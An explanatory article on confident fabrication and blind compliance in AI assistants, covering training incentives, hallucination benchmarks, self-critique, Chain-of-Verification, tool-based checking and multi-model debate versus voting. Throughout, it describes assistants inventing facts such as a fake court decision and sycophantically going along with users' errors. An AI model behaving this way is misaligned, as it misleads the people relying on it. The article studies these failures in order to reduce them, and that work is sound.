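# Internal disagreement and escalation as remedies for confident fabrication and blind compliance in AI assistants

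## What are confident fabrication and blind compliance, and what remedy is proposed?

Confident fabrication and blind compliance are two failures of AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An assistant fabricates confidently when it invents a false statement and presents it as fact. It complies blindly when it carries out a request, or accepts a claim, that it had grounds to question. One group of remedies uses internal disagreement to test an answer before the user sees it. A model criticises its own draft, several models argue, or one model checks another's work. If the models cannot settle a disagreement, it goes to a person.

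These assistants run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. They write just as fluently when the content is false as when it is true, so a reader cannot identify the invented parts by tone.

Suppose a user is preparing a court filing. They paste in the court's scheduling order, mention that the filing is due on 21 March, and ask for three court decisions that support their argument. The user has misread the order, which sets the deadline at 12 March. The assistant replies with three decisions, each with a case name, a court and a year. Two of them exist, but the assistant made up the third, and it doesn't mention the deadline.

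That reply contains both failures, and each needs a different check. Searching a legal database would reveal the invented decision but not the wrong deadline. Comparing the order with the user's message would catch the deadline error, but it wouldn't show whether the cases exist. If all three decisions had been genuine, the assistant would have asserted nothing false, but the user would still have filed nine days late. Fabrication concerns what the assistant asserts, while compliance concerns what it goes along with. *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making* also treats hallucination and sycophancy as separate challenges.

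"Hallucination" is the usual name for false output from a language model, and confident fabrication is the overconfident kind. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use a narrower term, confabulation, for answers that are both arbitrary and incorrect, and they list made-up legal precedents among the problems that hold back adoption. Sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user or another model at the expense of accuracy, is one cause of blind compliance, but an assistant can also comply blindly because it never compared the two dates. If the user had never pasted in the order, the assistant could not have known that the date was wrong, so its silence would not be blind compliance.

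### Calibration and abstention

A system can avoid fabrication without knowing everything if it can tell when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the answer is right. For example, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration is not the same as knowledge. In a city where it rains one day in three, a forecaster could announce a 33% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell which days will be rainy.

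Abstention means declining to answer, or saying "I do not know". A well-calibrated system can abstain when it estimates that its answer is unlikely to be right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe a model that failed to abstain. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

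OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, points out that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial machine that never hallucinates. It consists of a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, and it outputs "I don't know" to everything else. Such a machine would be reliable but not very useful, so the practical problem is to abstain on the right questions.

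### Why training rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace confident fabrication to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to imitate the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. They prove that a model can produce false statements even if it learned only from true ones. Their proof compares the task of writing statements with the easier task of judging whether statements are true.

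Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and sort it. Any language model can do the sorting, because it assigns a probability to every statement, and one can count everything above a cutoff as valid. The proof shows that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts:

error rate in writing ≳ 2 × error rate in sorting

The exact bound subtracts two terms, which are small when the model is calibrated and each question has many more wrong answers than right ones. Spelling has patterns to learn, so sorting is easy and the minimum writing error is low. Because birthdays follow no pattern, a model that never saw a particular birthday in training can do little better than chance when it sorts, and a sorting error near 50% raises the minimum writing error towards 100%.

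The result also gives a rough estimate of how much a model will invent. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model (one fresh from pretraining) should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's idea that the share of things seen only once in a sample is a good estimate of the share not yet seen. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that one-off details lead to unavoidable errors, while recurring regularities such as grammar do not.

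Court decisions look much like birthdays in this respect. A landmark ruling appears in thousands of documents, but a minor procedural appeal may appear in only one or two, and a model can't work out the year or the holding from the parties' names. *PhantomBench* (2026) describes it as well established that models fabricate more about concepts that are rarer in their training data. It lists law among the fields where this is most worrying, because users turn to a model for expertise they lack themselves.

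The second stage, post-training, is supposed to turn this imitator of text into a dependable assistant. It does remove some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. But developers judge their progress by benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. If two models have identical knowledge, the one that always guesses will score and rank higher than the one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

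They propose to change the scoring and to tell the model about it. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being right can then expect

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points from answering, which is more than zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point. With a threshold of 90% it costs nine, and a model that is 70% sure of a case citation does better to keep it to itself.

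The claim about pretraining is better established than the one about post-training, because it is a theorem, subject to its assumptions. The post-training claim is an argument from incentives, which proves that guessing raises scores but not how far any particular developer followed that incentive. The calibration of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, provides some support. On multiple-choice questions, its stated probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward method that developers use in post-training.

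### Why training on approval rewards agreement

Much of post-training relies on human approval. People compare replies and mark the ones they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these preferences, and the assistant then learns to produce replies that the reward model rates highly. As a result, the assistant picks up whatever the raters like, including things they would not defend on reflection.

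*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible invention can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. A reply that corrects the user is also less pleasant to read than one that simply does the task. If raters mark such replies down even slightly, the assistant learns over many thousands of comparisons to leave corrections out. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* describes the result as a systematic tendency to agree with users and avoid contradiction, and warns that it does the most harm when a researcher offers an interpretation and asks for criticism.

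So one training method can contribute to both failures. In the court-filing case, it favours giving a complete list of three decisions over giving two and an apology, and it favours saying nothing about the date.

### How often current models guess

Models differ greatly in how they respond to questions at the limits of their knowledge. The firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 hard factual questions on 42 topics, some of them legal. The model gets no documents or search tools. It is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

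From these grades the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate. The current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines it as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate excludes questions that the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% means that on half of the remaining questions, the model gave a wrong answer when it could have abstained or given a partial one.

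The autumn 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* and *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (both 2026), except those for Carbon at medium effort, which come from the test's own results page. The "effort" setting controls how much computation a model uses for reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
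|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 4% |

Effort settings differ across developers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), "high" is the top setting for Argon, while the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at a setting called "max". Effort can matter, since Carbon's rate nearly triples between medium and high, a difference of seven points. But the gap between Carbon at high effort and Claude Opus 5.5 is much larger, at 39 points.

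A low rate also doesn't make a model good, since a system that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Argon, with a rate of 4%, answered 48% of questions correctly, against 58% for Carbon at high effort. Out of every hundred questions, Carbon failed to answer 42 correctly and gave false answers to 11% of those, or about 5. For Claude Opus 5.5 the firm reports a net score (percentage correct minus percentage incorrect) of 48, which together with its rate of 50% implies about 65 correct answers and 17 false ones. It apparently answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also gives more than three times as many false answers. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2, at max effort, has the best net score of all, 67, with 79% correct. It still gives about 12 false answers in a hundred, which is more than half of the questions it did not get right.

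General ability is a poor guide to any of this. In the first round of tests, in 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, with a hallucination rate of 81%. The much smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right but had a rate of 26%. (The firm has since removed the easier questions, so these numbers do not compare directly with those of 2026.)

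No model in these tests debated another model or submitted its answer to a reviewer. The results ranged from 4% to 59% among single models answering alone, so a developer can greatly reduce fabrications by choosing or training a model that abstains. Internal review has to improve on that simpler option by enough to justify the extra work. The test doesn't measure blind compliance, because its questions contain no misread deadlines. Its net score also deducts only one point for a wrong answer, so by the arithmetic above a model gains from guessing whenever it is more than 50% sure, which is too low a threshold for a citation in court.

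### The remedy as a sequence

The proposed remedy puts extra steps between the first draft and the reply:

1. **Draft.** The assistant writes an answer.
2. **Challenge.** Something looks for faults in it. The challenger may be the same model rereading its own work (self-critique), other models that answer the question themselves and argue about the result (debate), or a reviewer that checks the draft without producing an answer of its own.
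3. **Revise or hold.** The system changes the draft, or keeps it if the objection is wrong.
4. **Answer, abstain or escalate.** To escalate is to hand the case on, by a set rule, to a further check, a stronger model, the user or an expert.

In the court-filing case, a good challenger would ask where the third decision comes from and would notice that the order sets the deadline as 12 March. The assistant would look for the decision, fail to find it, and drop it. It could not settle the deadline the same way, because the court might have granted an extension that the user did not mention. So it would return two decisions, say that it found no third, and ask the user about the date before continuing.

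*From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (Jain, 2026) proposes a remedy for blind compliance. The assistant keeps an explicit record of "load-bearing" premises, meaning those whose truth affects which action is right, and of which ones are still in dispute. No consequential action goes ahead while a load-bearing premise is unsettled, unless the human expert overrides the block and the system logs the risk. In Jain's example, a physics teacher wants to move a student on to harder material because he scored 85% on drills, even though he cannot explain the physics. An agreeable assistant would supply the harder exercises, whereas Jain's would point out that the plan treats drill scores as proof of understanding and suggest a short test of that understanding. Jain also warns against indiscriminate challenge and would reserve it for premises that could change the decision. This is a position paper, and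 it reports no experiment testing whether the design works.

The sequence rests on two assumptions. The first is that the challenger sees errors that the author missed. There is some reason to expect this, since checking an answer is in a sense easier than writing one, and a model that is guessing often gives inconsistent answers to the same question, as with the three birthdays. But the proof by Kalai and colleagues counts against this assumption for the facts that matter most. Models invent one-off details because they cannot tell the true ones from the false ones, and a challenger with the same training and no access to a database cannot either. The challenger is more likely to catch the deadline error, because the correct date is in the conversation.

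The other assumption is that the system responds correctly to the challenge. The assistant may instead keep the third decision when the challenger rightly objects to it (a missed correction), or delete a genuine decision when the challenger wrongly objects to it (a false reversal). Suppose, to use invented figures, that 10 of 100 drafts contain an error, the challenger spots 5 of them, and the system repairs 4. Suppose also that the challenger raises a mistaken objection to 10 of the 90 sound drafts, and the system accepts 5 of those objections. Review has then repaired four drafts and spoiled five. The better the first drafts are, the more sound drafts there are to spoil, and the more important it is that the system rejects mistaken objections.

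## Can a model catch its own fabrications by criticising its own draft?

A model can catch some of the errors in its own draft, mainly those it already has the information to correct. Self-critique takes fewer resources than any other kind of internal review, since it needs only one model and a few extra prompts. Later work followed three designs from 2023. One has the model criticise and rewrite its draft, one has it answer separate questions about its claims, and one gives it tools such as a search engine.

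### Criticising and rewriting

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) builds a loop from three prompts. The first asks the model for a draft. The second shows the model its draft and asks it to name the faulty phrases and propose concrete changes. The third asks for a new version that acts on the feedback. The loop repeats up to four times, and each round includes the earlier drafts and feedback so that the model doesn't repeat its mistakes.

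Across seven tasks, the OpenAI models of the time gained about 20 percentage points on average by revising their own drafts. The gains were especially large where quality was a matter of preference. In dialogue, for example, judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply to its first one 74.6% of the time. On school maths problems, though, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback on its own maths answers was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Scores rose by more than five points when an outside source told the models which answers were wrong, so they could repair some errors they had missed. None of the seven tasks tested factual recall, so the average gain is a poor guide to whether models can catch their own fabrications.

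Some of the gain also came from a feedback prompt that explained the task better than the opening prompt did. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, on a task that asked for a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts. Revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%, but when they put the fuller instructions in the opening prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered that to 75.1%.

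### Asking about claims separately

Chain-of-Verification was aimed directly at false facts. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, divide the work into four steps:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and writes questions that would test the claims in it.
3. It answers those questions.
4. It rewrites the draft in the light of the answers.

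In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When then asked where she was born, it correctly answered Chicago, and it left her out of the final list.

If the prompt at step 3 still includes the draft, the model tends to repeat what it wrote, so the "factored" version puts each question in a fresh prompt without the draft. A further version, "factor+revise", adds a prompt asking the model to compare each answer with the draft and flag any conflict.

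The researchers tested these versions on Llama 65B, an open model from Meta. When it wrote short biographies, an automatic fact-checker confirmed 55.9% of the claims in the plain drafts. That share rose to 60.8% with the draft in view, 63.7% with factored questions and 71.4% with the added comparison. The biographies also shrank, from an average of 16.6 claims to 12.3. Multiplying these figures suggests that false claims fell from about 7.3 per biography to 3.5, and true ones from about 9.3 to 8.8. That is a good trade for a reader worried about fabrication. The trade was less favourable on lists of people by profession and birthplace, where false names fell from 2.95 per list to 0.68 but correct names also fell by about a third, from 0.59 to 0.38.

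The method works because a model can get a fact wrong in a draft but right when asked about it separately. Only about 17% of the names in those lists were right, yet the model answered about 70% of the separate questions about individual names correctly. Open questions worked better than yes/no questions. In examples with ChatGPT, the model tended to agree with the claim in a yes/no question whether it was true or false.

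All the answers still come from the same memory as the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the method can therefore confirm false statements, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. In the biography test, the search-based assistant Perplexity AI still did better on very rare facts.

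### Checking claims with tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) lets the model consult an outside source before it criticises itself. For factual questions, the model drafts an answer and writes a Google query. It reads up to 400 characters from the top result, writes a critique and corrects the answer. It does this up to three times, stopping early if the answer no longer changes.

The researchers drew 500 questions from each of three question sets and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. CRITIC raised the average score by 5.6 points for one GPT-3.5 model and by 7.7 for ChatGPT. When the researchers removed the search engine and had the models write the evidence themselves, the changes were −0.03 and +2.33 points. Nearly all of the benefit for the GPT-3.5 model, and most of it for ChatGPT, came from the search.

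Looking things up explains only part of CRITIC's improvement, because CRITIC also beat a method that searched from the start, by 5.1 and 8.2 points. When the researchers allowed corrections only to wrong answers, the gains rose to 10.3 and 12.4 points. So in normal use, changing answers that were already right lowered both models' scores by about 4.7 points.

### The arithmetic of revision

Whether revision helps depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are right, *r* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. Accuracy after revision is

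*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Take *a* = 0.80, *r* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.06. Of 100 answers, 80 start out right, and revision breaks 4.8 of them. It repairs 4 of the 20 wrong ones. Accuracy slips to 0.792, even though the repair rate is more than three times the break rate. Revision helps only when

*b* < *r*(1 − *a*)/*a*

which in this case means a break rate below 0.05. The limit tightens quickly as the first answers improve:

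| Initial accuracy | Break rate at which a 20% repair rate brings no gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 95% | 1.1% |

In early experiments by Huang and colleagues, models became less accurate when asked to review their answers without tools or hints. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. According to the researchers, the wrong options often look relevant, so a prompt to look for problems pushes the model towards one of them. Rewording the review prompt did not raise accuracy above its starting level.

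Some earlier studies had reported large improvements on the same tests, but their systems used the answer key, which a real user doesn't have, to decide when to stop revising. This guarantees a break rate of zero, because the system never revises a correct answer. GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed work published up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. Self-correction did work where an answer divides into parts that the model can check separately, as with the lists in Chain-of-Verification. It also worked with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training on corrections. Kamoi and colleagues identify producing the feedback as the bottleneck, which fits ChatGPT's tendency to approve its own maths. They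 also call for comparing revised answers with the best first answer the model can give, since otherwise revision gets credit for improvements that a better initial prompt would have achieved.

### What newer models do

Three studies count repairs and breaks when newer models revise their answers without outside feedback. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles, hard exam questions and word games. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retested Self-Refine on puzzles and competition maths. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) covered 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on up to three tests each, for 82 combinations of model and test. The table gives selected results. Where a study did not state repair and break rates, they are calculated from the shares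 it reported.

| Study | Model and task | Before | After | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Stav and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5, expert exam | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| Stav and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, expert exam | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |
| Wan and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1, Game of 24 | 84.7% | 52.0% | 33% | 45% |
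| Zhang | Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 88.2% | 35% | 5.4% |
| Zhang | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 43.0% | 35% | 19% |
| Zhang | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 86.1% | 48% | 4.2% |

In the logic puzzles, the model must set a list of true/false variables so that every condition holds. A solution is hard to find but can be checked mechanically, and revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average across the five models. On the expert exam, Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 2.5 points after revision but abandoned more than three quarters of the answers it had got right. It seems to have swapped one guess for another. A small rise in accuracy like this is no evidence that the model can tell its true answers from its false ones.

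Stav and colleagues conclude that revision helps most where the model can check an answer or where the problem needs long reasoning. But DeepSeek-R1's result on Game of 24 shows that an easily checked task is not enough by itself. The player combines four numbers to make 24, and anyone can verify a solution in seconds, yet revision turned almost half of the model's correct solutions into wrong ones. Across their five tasks, Wan and colleagues found that one round of Self-Refine lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 69% to 61% and that of OpenAI's o3-mini from 73% to 70%. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. When the researchers replaced the critique with a step in which the model restated the problem's variables and constraints, the scores rose to 72% and 78% respectively. The harm may therefore come more from asking the model to criticise its answer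 than from having it reconsider the problem.

In Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations. Most of these losses were on the reading questions, where 20 of 28 models did worse. Llama-3.1-70B corrected more than a third of its errors on that test but still lost accuracy, because it also changed more than about 4.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, the break-even point given its starting accuracy. The largest gain on school maths, by Llama-3.1-8B, should be read with some caution because the model started at only 17.4%. Llama-2, an older though larger model, scored 62.0% on a sample of the same test in experiments by Huang and colleagues. A weak first attempt may explain part of Llama-3.1-8B's improvement, which is the flaw that Kamoi and colleagues had described.

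Stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be harder to fix. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Li that weaker models correct their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

Zhang also tried revising only some answers, using a "gate", a small classifier that examines the first answer, including signs of the model's confidence, and decides whether to revise it. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with it, and 86.0% with the gate. On a test of causal reasoning, revision raised another model's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, but its gate prevented the entire gain. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not prove that every gate was tested on fresh questions. A developer would need to measure *r* and *b* on the actual task before choosing a policy. The wording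 of the revision instruction also matters. In a comparison of five wordings on 11 models, all five lowered average accuracy on the reading questions, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least.

### Why models overlook errors in their own text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these causes by inserting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. In the simplest example, the question is 1 + 1 and the wrong answer is 3. The model corrects the mistake when it appears in the user's message, but ends its reply without correcting it when the mistake is its own.

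Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

A model that corrects 80% of the user's errors but only 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%, the relative drop between the two rates. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without built-in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut it by 89.3% without further training. The models could evidently correct many of these errors but needed a prompt to do so.

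One explanation is the training data. People who write example answers for an assistant usually submit polished ones, without false starts. In the ordinary training sets that Tsui examined, the typical example contained no correction words such as "wait" or "however". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the median example contained 30 in one set and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. Reasoning models have little or no blind spot on this test, which suggests that the problem is less severe in current assistants that reason before answering.

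The other explanation concerns the labels that mark who wrote each piece of text. Tsui measured how the internal activity of two small models differed when an error was the user's rather than their own. Shifting that activity towards the pattern for the user's errors made the models correct themselves more often. "Wait" seems to work in a largely separate way, since it hardly moved the activity in that direction.

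Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, obtained a similar effect by changing only the label that shows where a statement came from. They took a wrong step from a model's reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and repeated it word for word as a message from the user, a tool or the system's memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the step. Final answers did not improve, because the models had often worked out the right result without mentioning the error. The explicit rejections are still useful to a person inspecting the reasoning. A review in a fresh session or by another model also changes the label.

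The 64.5% figure comes from inserted errors, though, so it does not measure how often assistants overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also collected errors that models had made themselves, in maths and in factual answers, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have had the knowledge to catch more, but attributing the errors to someone else still left roughly nine out of ten uncaught.

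### Slips and gaps in knowledge

Errors can be divided into slips and gaps in knowledge. A slip is an error that the model has the means to catch, such as a miscalculation or a politician on the wrong list. A gap is a fact that the model never learned or cannot recall reliably. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), states that when an error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, internal feedback cannot identify the missing information.

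The misread deadline in the court-filing case is closer to a slip, because the correct date is in the conversation. A specific question ("What deadline does the order set?") is more likely to make the assistant compare the two dates than a general request to review the answer.

An assistant usually invents a court decision because it lacks knowledge of minor rulings, which are rare in its training text. Rereading the draft doesn't help, because the invented name, court and year still look plausible. Stricter self-criticism may not help either, because an assistant that deletes every citation it is unsure about will remove real ones too.

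Separate questions can sometimes reveal that a model doesn't know something, even if they don't produce the correct answer. Suppose the system asks several times, in fresh prompts, which court decided the case and in what year. A model that made the case up may give different answers, as DeepSeek-V3 did with the three birthdays. The assistant can then drop the citation or say that it could not confirm it. This check fails when the model gives the same false answer every time. Asking "Is this a real case?" is even less reliable, given how readily ChatGPT agreed with yes/no questions.

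Looking the case up changes the result because the record does not depend on the model's memory. If a legal database covers the court and the period but has no such decision, that is strong evidence that the model invented it. If the decision exists, the assistant can check its year and holding against the draft. CRITIC lost this kind of information when the researchers removed its search engine.

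A lookup can still go wrong. Tayal and colleagues note that a model may receive accurate output from a tool but misinterpret what caused the problem. An assistant that reads only 400 characters of one web page could also miss a real but little-known decision and then delete a valid citation. To check a citation properly, the assistant needs to search a database with known coverage and read the decision, since a real case may not support the user's argument.

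## Does debate between models beat asking one model several times?

On the evidence so far, debate usually does not beat asking one model several times. In a debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. This generally gives better results than a single answer, but taking the most common of several independent answers brings most of the same improvement without any discussion. Debate did slightly better in a few experiments. Most of the tests used small or older models and questions with one short correct answer, so the effect on factual writing by leading models is largely unknown.

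### Debate for a judge and debate for a better answer

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way for a person to supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Two agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the more truthful and useful information, and training rewards only the winner. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one agent proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't have to think of the passport, because each agent had a reason to look for flaws in the other's answer.

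Debate works only if refuting a lie is easier than telling one, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question. In their first test, two agents revealed single pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that had to name the digit. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Later studies with written texts had conflicting results on whether debate helps a judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes several of them. It also describes a known weakness of debate, which is that an agent defending a wrong answer can build an argument too long and complicated for its opponent to rebut briefly.

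Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training. Once the agents have learned to answer honestly, they can answer without debating. A different kind of debate matters for confident fabrication. It runs each time a user asks a question and is meant to improve the answer. It usually has no judge, and the agents have not been trained to win. They are only instructed to take one another's answers into account, so no agent has a particular incentive to expose an error.

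### The original protocol and its biography test

The claim that this second kind of debate improves factual accuracy goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Their protocol has four steps:

1. Several copies of one model answer the question separately.
2. The system pastes the other copies' answers into each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response.
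3. All the copies revise at the same time.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds, by which point the copies have nearly always settled on one answer.

One of their examples is a sum about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The first agent answered 225, and the second answered 595, the correct total. After reading the second agent's solution, the first corrected its number of rubies but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. A round later it accepted 595. In its last message it agreed with the second agent without giving a new calculation, so we can't tell from the transcript whether the argument convinced it or it merely gave way.

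For the factual test, Du and colleagues compiled reference biographies of 524 well-known computer scientists, asked a ChatGPT model to write its own, and scored how accurately these matched the reference facts. One agent scored 66.0, one agent that reflected on its own draft scored 68.3, and three debating agents scored 73.8. The researchers observed that agents tended to disagree about facts they were unsure of and then leave them out, which would be a useful way to remove fabrications. However, the scoring starts from the reference facts, so it may not penalize fabrications about anything the reference doesn't cover.

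The biography test also had no voting arm, so it cannot separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of having three drafts instead of one. The maths tasks did include a vote. On arithmetic, debate scored 81.8% and a majority vote 69.0%, a large difference. On school maths the scores were 85.0% and 81.0%, each uncertain by about four points. But the vote used three answers, while the three debaters wrote at least six in total.

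### Why a vote is the right comparison

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and its attempts are independent. Someone asks it three times and takes the majority answer. The chance that all three attempts are right is 0.7³, or 34.3%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, an improvement of more than eight points, even though no attempt has influenced another. Five attempts raise the figure to 83.7%, and nine raise it to 90.1%.

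If a study compares three debating agents with a single answer and finds a gain of eight points, the gain may come entirely from the extra attempts. To isolate the effect of discussion, the study has to compare debate with a vote over the same number of answers. Three agents that each write in three rounds produce nine answers, so the fair comparison is a vote over nine samples from one model. Even this comparison slightly favours debate, because the agents use extra computation to read one another's answers.

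Voting favors the most common answer, so if a model is right only 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the majority of three attempts is right 35.2% of the time. Real gains are also smaller than the formula predicts, because a model's attempts tend to share errors. Voting also requires answers that a program can count, such as a number or an option from A to D. Two biographies are almost never identical, so a system would have to split them into separate claims first.

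### Taking the vote before the discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the effect of voting from the effect of debate by counting votes before the debate began. Five copies of a model answered each question, and the majority answer was the voting result. The copies then debated for two, three or five rounds, and a second vote decided the debate's final answer. In one version every copy read all the others' answers, in another each read only some, and in a third a central agent merged the answers. The seven tests covered arithmetic, school maths, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense and judging which of two replies people prefer.

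| Model | One answer | Best debate | Vote on the five opening answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

These are averages over the seven tests. Debate scored lower than the vote, even though every debate began with the same five answers and then added more. The arithmetic test has a lot of influence on this result, though. Qwen's vote was right 99% of the time on that test, compared with 76% for the debate version with the best average. Without arithmetic, Qwen's debate and vote are nearly level at 73.4% and 73.2%, but Llama's vote still leads by 2.3 points. On school maths, a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, also scored about the same with both methods, at 94.0% for the best debate and 94.3% for the vote.

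Choi and colleagues explain the result with a theorem. In their model, an agent's belief resembles an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws a ball at random. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds a ball of that colour to its urn. Suppose that every agent starts with seven red balls for the right answer and three blue balls for a wrong one. The next answer that an agent reads is red with probability 0.7, which brings its urn to 8 red balls out of 11. Otherwise the answer is blue, and the urn has 7 red balls out of 11. On average, the share of red balls becomes

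0.7 × 8/11 + 0.3 × 7/11 = 0.7

which is exactly where it started. A single debate may drift towards the right answer or away from it, but over many debates the drifts cancel out. If *p*ₜ is an agent's belief in the right answer after round *t*, the theorem states that

expected *p*ₜ, given everything before round *t* = *p*ₜ₋₁

Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. The experiments fit this description fairly well, because the average accuracy of the individual agents barely changed from round to round.

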